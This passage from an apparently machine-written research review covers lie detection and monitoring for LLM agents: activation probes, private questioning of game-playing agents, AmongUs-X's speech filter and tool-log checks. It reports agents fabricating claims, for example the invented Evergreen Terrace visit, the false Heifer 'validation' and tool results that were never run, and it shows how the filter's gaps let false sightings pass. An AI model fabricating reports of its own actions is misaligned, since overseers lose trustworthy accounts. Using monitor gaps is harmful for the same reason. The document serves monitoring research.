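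Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also found that probes trained on dishonesty did not transfer to TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with correct and incorrect answers, when the model was not told to be dishonest. They suggest that the model was still trying to answer truthfully, so there was no dishonest intent to detect. If that is right, a probe for lying might not flag a sincere false memory.

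The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers supplied the wrong answers, which the model may have recognised as wrong. A probe trained on TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers also did well on the game, so the signals for falsehood and for deception may overlap.

*Telling FIBS* provides stronger evidence that a probe can detect more than the text reveals. In one test, two versions of a model each denied having a particular hidden goal, in transcripts with the same structure. Only one version had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. The best probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 99.5%.

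*Telling FIBS* trained its probes on "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. In the training data, a model counts as believing something if the text in front of the model contains clear evidence for it. By this standard, a crew member's false claim would be a knowing falsehood only if its notes clearly showed that the claim was false.

| Bob's notes for tick 3 | Bob says he saw Diana in Weapons | Label |
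|---|---|---|
| "Diana in Weapons" (false) | Repeats a false memory | Not a knowing falsehood |
| "Diana in Security" (correct) | Lies | Knowing falsehood |
| "Diana in Security" (correct) | Writes the wrong room by accident | Knowing falsehood |
| Nothing | Guesses | Unclear |

A probe trained on such labels might therefore separate misremembering from misreporting, but it has no reason to separate a lie from a slip.

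The dataset's crew members also can't show whether the probes distinguish mistakes from lies, because the dataset has no category for sincere errors about where a player was. Honest players rarely lie, so the researchers instructed them to make all their false statements, including 1,673 in the Werewolf games. The crew members' false statements are therefore all deliberate. A test would require running the probes on crew members' unprompted false claims, divided by whether their notes were correct.

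A model playing a character with false beliefs is a somewhat similar case. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models that took on personas such as a conspiracy theorist. It defines a lie by what the model's ordinary assistant character believes, and many of the probes failed by that standard. If they failed because they followed the persona's beliefs instead, they might also classify a crew member's false memory as sincere, which would be correct for a test of lying but not for a detector of falsehoods.

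A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many deceptive runs at a usable threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set for 1%. The false-alarm rate could be much higher on honest mistakes, which are harder to distinguish from lies than neutral turns are.

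The agents in that test ran on Gemini, but the activations came from replaying their transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe of this kind can detect signs of deception in the text, but it can't read Gemini's own activations. Outsiders can't read the activations of QUACK's three models either, because the companies offer them only through an interface that returns text.

### Asking the agent in private

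A more direct test needs no access to activations. Before an agent speaks at a meeting, the experimenter asks it privately where it was and whom it saw at particular ticks, then compares both the private answer and the public statement with the log.

| Private answer | Public statement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Weapons | He misreported, through a lie or a slip |
| Weapons | Weapons | He misremembered |
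| "I don't know" | Weapons | He guessed because the meeting called for an answer |
| A different room each time | Weapons | He has no stable record |
| Weapons | Security | The discussion corrected him, or he tried to lie and happened to tell the truth |

The experimenter should put the question to a copy of the agent's prompt and then discard the copy, so that neither the question nor the answer enters the agent's memory and affects the game. The question should allow "I don't know" as an answer and avoid suggesting a room. Asking several times would show whether the answer is stable. Asking both before the discussion and just before Bob's turn would show whether he had picked up hearsay in between.

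An agent that answers correctly in private can retrieve the fact when asked directly, but it may still have failed to retrieve it while composing a longer speech. To tell lies from slips, the experimenter could generate the speech several more times from the same prompt. An accidental error should usually disappear in some of the repeats, while a planned alibi should recur. *Telling FIBS* used a similar check on models that gave in to pressure from a user. It generated each final answer eight more times and kept the example only if the model gave in again in at least a quarter of the repeats.

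Impostors are harder to question because they may keep up their cover story in private. *Telling FIBS* suggests neutral elicitation, in which the experimenter changes the prompt just enough to remove the incentive to lie and checks whether the answer changes. For an impostor, the question could come from the game engine, with a promise that no player will see the reply. The experimenter could also ask the impostor where it made its last kill. If it denies the kill, its private answers about other rooms aren't reliable evidence of what it remembers.

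No published study appears to have run this test on claims about place. Xu and colleagues came close when they questioned an agent playing a werewolf after it had posed as a villager. But their question told the agent that it was a werewolf and asked it to explain why it had done so, so it could have made up a motive afterwards. The memory benchmarks that quiz agents about their own games have private answers and a log, but the agents never make public statements to compare with them.

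Mirakhor questions agents at nearly the right moments, before and after each discussion, but asks only how likely each player is to be an impostor. Adding a question about rooms would be a small change. AmongUs-X computes an alibi for each impostor in advance and gives the impostor a list of lies to choose from. A false claim that matches the prepared alibi is very likely deliberate, while one that doesn't may well be a mistake.

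In QUACK, privately asking every survivor once before each meeting would add about six model calls to the average game's 107.5. Researchers could then measure the share of the impostors' false claims that they also got wrong in private, and use it instead of the rough estimate of three-fifths.

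## Checking claims while the agent is still running

QUACK's software finds false claims after a game has ended, when the players have already voted based on them. AmongUs-X's simulator checks the draft of each speech against its log before the other players hear it, and sends a draft that fails back to the agent.

### How the speech filter works

Mirakhor calls the filter the Speaking Score validator. For each speaker, the simulator builds a "reality table" of the rooms the speaker has visited, the players it saw in each, and any kills or vent use it witnessed. The simulator then searches the draft for fixed patterns of words and adds up points.

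| Pattern in the draft | Points |
|---|---|
| Mentions a kill, and the agent witnessed one | +20 |
| Mentions a vent, and the agent saw someone use one | +18 |
| "I was with X in R", and the agent did see X there | +12 |
| Argues that two rooms are too far apart | +8 |
| "I saw X in R" | +5 |
| "I was in A, so you weren't in B" | −20 |
| Mentions timesteps or other workings of the game | −50 |
| An impostor admits a kill, or admits being in the room where it killed | −50 |
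| "I was in R", "I saw X in R" or "X was not in R", where the agent never visited R | −100 |

If the total is negative, the simulator discards the draft and prompts the agent for another, identifying the broken rule. The agent gets two more attempts. If all three drafts fail, the simulator uses the one with the highest score and logs a warning, so a claim flagged as impossible can still reach the meeting.

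A draft that makes a claim about an unvisited room always fails, because the bonuses can't add up to the 100-point penalty if each counts once. Smaller penalties are easier to offset. For example, "I was in Admin, so you weren't in Storage" loses 20 points, but a speaker who also names a real companion (+12) and says that the rooms are too far apart (+8) scores zero and passes.

With the filter on, the crew's hallucination rate fell from 26.3% to 7.8%, and their rate of presenting hearsay as first-hand fell from 2.8% to 0.4%. But the share of impostors' utterances with a deceptive alibi rose from 17.8% to 54.6%, probably because the filter rejects an impostor's draft when it truthfully names the room where the impostor killed someone.

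### What the rules let through

Suppose Alice was in Cafeteria with Eve and then alone in Weapons, while Diana stayed in Security. The table shows the scores five possible drafts would get under the published rules.

| Alice's draft | Is it true? | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was with Eve in Cafeteria." | Yes | +12 | Passes |
| "I saw Diana in Security." | No, Alice never went there | −95 | Rejected |
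| "I saw Diana in Weapons." | No, Diana never went there | +5 | Passes |
| "I saw Eve in Cafeteria just before the meeting." | No, Alice had left by then | +5 | Passes |
| "I was in Weapons at T4." | Yes | −50 | Rejected |

The −100 rule depends only on whether Alice has ever been in the room she names, not on when she was there or who was with her. A false sighting in a room she has visited therefore earns the same five points as a true one. The reality table lists the players she saw in each room, but the simulator uses that list only to award the bonus for naming a companion. If Alice has visited Weapons but didn't see Diana there, she gets no bonus and no penalty for saying "I was with Diana in Weapons".

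The last row is a side effect of the rule against mentioning timesteps, which is meant to make the agents talk like players. The rule discourages them from giving exact times, but claims with exact times are the easiest to check, and the simulator relies on them when it checks alibis for listeners.

Some hearsay can pass too. If an agent says "I saw Player 3 vent" after only hearing the accusation, the sentence earns no bonus or penalty under the listed rules, so it scores zero and passes. The patterns could also reject an honest speaker. If Alice repeats that Frank said "I was in Medbay", a pattern might match the words as her own claim. Mirakhor acknowledges that the filter can miss false claims and reject valid ones, and suggests that a trained model might do better.

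The simulator could test sightings better with data it already stores. It records which players shared a room with the agent at each timestep, so it could check whether Alice and Diana were together at some point in the period Alice names. QUACK runs this test after the game. Turning free-form speech into claims is harder, and a language model that did so during the meeting would introduce its own extraction errors.

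### A fall larger than the number of rewrites

In games between different models, the filter triggered rewrites on roughly 6% to 9% of meeting turns. Some of these rewrites had nothing to do with places and were triggered by words like "timestep", which often appear in reasoning models' speech. In the filter test, the crew's hallucination rate fell by 18.5 points, more than twice the highest rewrite rate, even though replacing bad drafts can't by itself fix more utterances than the filter replaces.

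The two figures come from different games, and Mirakhor doesn't name the model in the filter test. A small model that often invents rooms could have triggered far more rewrites. Blocking one false claim may also stop later speakers from repeating it. Or the test may have switched off more than the published rules, since parroting also fell by about two-thirds and none of those rules penalises repetition.

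The measured improvement also depends on how Mirakhor counted hallucinations, which the thesis doesn't explain. If the same patterns did the filtering and the counting, the count would miss the same errors as the filter. For example, if 40 of 100 utterances contained a false claim and the patterns could recognise 26 of them, a filter that cut those 26 to 8 would lower the measured rate by about 70%. The true rate would fall by only 45%, from 40 to 22, because the filter would leave the other 14 alone. The true improvement would be smaller still if some agents "corrected" a sighting in an unvisited room by moving it to a visited one.

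The remaining 7.8% gives only a weak hint. With shared patterns, every remaining hallucination would come from a speech whose three drafts all failed. If 26.3% of first drafts fail, each rewrite must then fail with probability

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.078}{0.263}} \approx 54\%,$$

even though the simulator has just told the agent which rule it broke. That seems high for a strong model but quite possible for a three-billion-parameter one. Running a claim-by-claim check like QUACK's on both sets of transcripts would settle the matter, because it uses neither the patterns nor the points.

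Even if the whole improvement is real, 7.8% is the error rate of a model helped by a correct table and up to two hints, so it no longer measures the model's memory. To measure memory, researchers would have to save every first draft and score it before any hint. AmongUs-X's comparison of claimed and visited rooms has the same problem, because it scores speech that has already been through the filter. Weak models probably get more corrections than strong ones, so the filter may make the two groups look more alike than they are.

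### The shopkeeper at Evergreen Terrace

Outside games, the closest thing to an event log is the harness's record of messages and tool calls. A tool call is the model's request for the software to do something, such as run a search or send an email.

In a 2025 report on Project Vend, Anthropic described how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, which staff from the evaluation company Andon Labs restocked. On March 31 the agent reported discussing restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. It then claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign a contract. According to Futurism, the agent made this second false claim in reply to an Andon cofounder who had told it that it had hallucinated a phone call and that Andon had no main office.

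The agent's list of tools is enough to refute the visit. It could search the web, send messages, keep notes and change prices, but it had no tool for travelling anywhere. Checking the claimed conversation with Sarah would require searching every channel the agent used. The agent's own account of those channels was unreliable, because its instructions told it that it was using email when it was really using Slack, a chat service.

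In one case, an agent's notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. A program that checked the agent's claims against those notes would have confirmed the meeting. Checks therefore have to use records kept by software that the model can't write to.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes similar errors in the AI Village, where models from several companies share a group chat and each have a computer with internet access. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements, but only a few dozen arrived because the models had also invented most of the addresses.

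One of the false statements was that the charity Heifer International had validated a benefits-screening tool the agents had built. Heifer had turned the tool down in separate replies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the group that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Opus 4.1 had understood the rejection it received correctly, but its emails gradually came to describe the tool as validated by Heifer and "deploying globally". Its memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim. Opus was like a crew member who adopts another player's sighting, except that it also had first-hand evidence against the claim.

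Another Village model, OpenAI's o3, often made up placeholder data when it couldn't find the real thing and later treated it as genuine. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the other agents believed o3 had a list of 93 contacts, which didn't exist, and lost more than eight hours to it. A review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it intended to fabricate something and then did. Because the review counted only cases with a stated intention, it doesn't give the rate of false reports. The emails about Heifer, for example, came with no such statement.

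The Village ran one copy of each model with one accumulated memory, so these cases show what can happen but not how often. Tekofsky also found that models from late 2025 were more truthful than those from earlier in the year.

### Checking answers against tool calls

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and made a tool fail partway through. The agents ended 17.3% of the 2,100 such runs by asserting a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

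Their monitor then checked each answer before the agent could submit it. Ordinary code picked out the main values and sent the answer back if none of them appeared in any tool result. For sums, averages and counts, it repeated the calculation from the rows the agent had retrieved. Fabricated answers fell to 10.8%, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Part of the improvement came from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also advised the agent during the run once an error had appeared.

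An early version of the check asked a language model whether each answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Instructing the agent never to invent a value lowered fabrication to 13.7% with almost no loss of correct answers. Nobody has tried an equivalent instruction on QUACK's crew members.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The harness caused much of this. Among the commercial models, 469 runs had no completed tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The harness accepted the answer and never ran the tool, so the result in the answer was made up. A harness that rejected final answers following an unexecuted request would prevent many of these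 cases without any change to the model.

Gurram also tested a monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number absent from the tool results. On 475 tasks with checkable answers, it withheld 186 of GPT-4o-mini's answers. In a separate run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, compared with about 130 expected if the 186 had been chosen at random. One problem was that the monitor's pattern for finding numbers also matched list numbering and parts of dates.

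An earlier version of Gurram's paper claimed that the monitor reduced hallucinations in every model that used tools. Gurram withdrew the claim after replacing the original scoring method and finding that the gain came mostly from withholding answers. The original method had rated one model 63.4% correct, while a check against the tool records gave 5.6%. AmongUs-X's filter needs a similar control. The simulator could request rewrites at random, at the same rate as the filter, to show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right drafts to reject.

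Once a check has found an error, sending the agent back for more evidence may work better than asking it to rephrase. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) returned each flagged run to its last fact-gathering step and continued from there, which repaired 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for resampling. This requires evidence the agent can still reach, such as a file that a coding agent can usually reopen. A crew member at a meeting can't go back to tick 5.

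Errors can also show up in an agent's actions before it reports anything. *StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls among about 121,000 actions by coding agents, or roughly 8%. The search covered only calls that failed or that the harness rejected, so it would have missed hallucinated calls that ran without an error.

Other researchers have worked on making the record harder to fake. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs each tool signs a receipt with a key that the model can't access, so a call that never happened has no valid receipt. But an agent can still attach a genuine receipt to the wrong claim. For example, it could cite a receipt for visiting a room as evidence that it saw someone there. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties each claim to an exact passage in its source, the steps that produced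 the claim and the version of the source that the agent saw.

### What the record can't settle

This kind of check can confirm or refute fewer claims by a deployed agent than by an agent in a game. A game engine creates the world it logs, but a deployed agent's harness records only the agent's interactions with a world that exists independently.

| Statement | Best available record | What remains open |
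|---|---|---|
| "I emailed the charity." | Sent mail | Whether anyone received it |
| "The charity validated our tool." | The charity's replies | What it said elsewhere |
| "Revenue was $32,000." | The query result | Whether the result was complete |
| "Teachers use our game every day." | Perhaps none | Almost everything |

Gaps in the log are the most basic problem. In QUACK, a move that the log doesn't contain didn't happen. Outside a game, the agent may have acted through a channel that nobody recorded. Suppose a share $p$ of an agent's claims about its own actions is true, the log captures a share $c$ of real actions, and false claims never match an entry. When a claim has no entry, the probability that it is false is

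$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{no entry}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + p(1-c)}.$$

If 90% of the agent's claims are true ($p = 90\%$) and the log is complete, 100% of the flagged claims are false. That share drops to 69% if the log misses 5% of real actions, and to 36% if it misses 20%, which means nearly two-thirds of the flagged claims would be true. Entire logs can also be lost. Gurram had to leave the open-weight models' runs out of the main analysis because their step logs had not survived.

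A complete log can still contain wrong information. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, a tool returned half the rows of a table without any warning, and the agent reported revenue of $32,000. That figure matched the log, but the true figure was $48,750. With faults like this, the full monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and in 224 of 324 runs it never intervened because no error had appeared. Telling the agent not to invent values didn't help either, because it was reporting what it had received. The remedy therefore has to be a second source or a count of the expected rows.

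An agent can also create evidence for its own false claims. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that assumed it had booked two flights, without checking the page, and then added both to a real calendar as "confirmed". A later check of the calendar would find two entries supporting the claim that the flights were booked. The checking software has to trace who created each entry, and it shouldn't count the agent's own entries as confirmation.

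Claims about other people are the hardest to check. *Emergence World* (2026), a study of agents in simulated societies, checked a language model's accusations of deception against a ledger and the logged state of the world, and found that the model accused agents too often. Some lies were easy to confirm, such as an agent's statement that a proposal had passed when it had been voted down 37 hours earlier. But the confirmed totals are lower bounds, even though the world was entirely simulated.

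A check on the Village's outgoing mail could have caught the claim that Heifer validated the tool, because both refusals were in the agents' inboxes. It could not have disproved Opus 4.1's claim that many teachers were already using the group's puzzle game, because no record covers what every teacher does. For that claim, the check could at most have required the agent to cite a message from a teacher and held the email back if there wasn't one.
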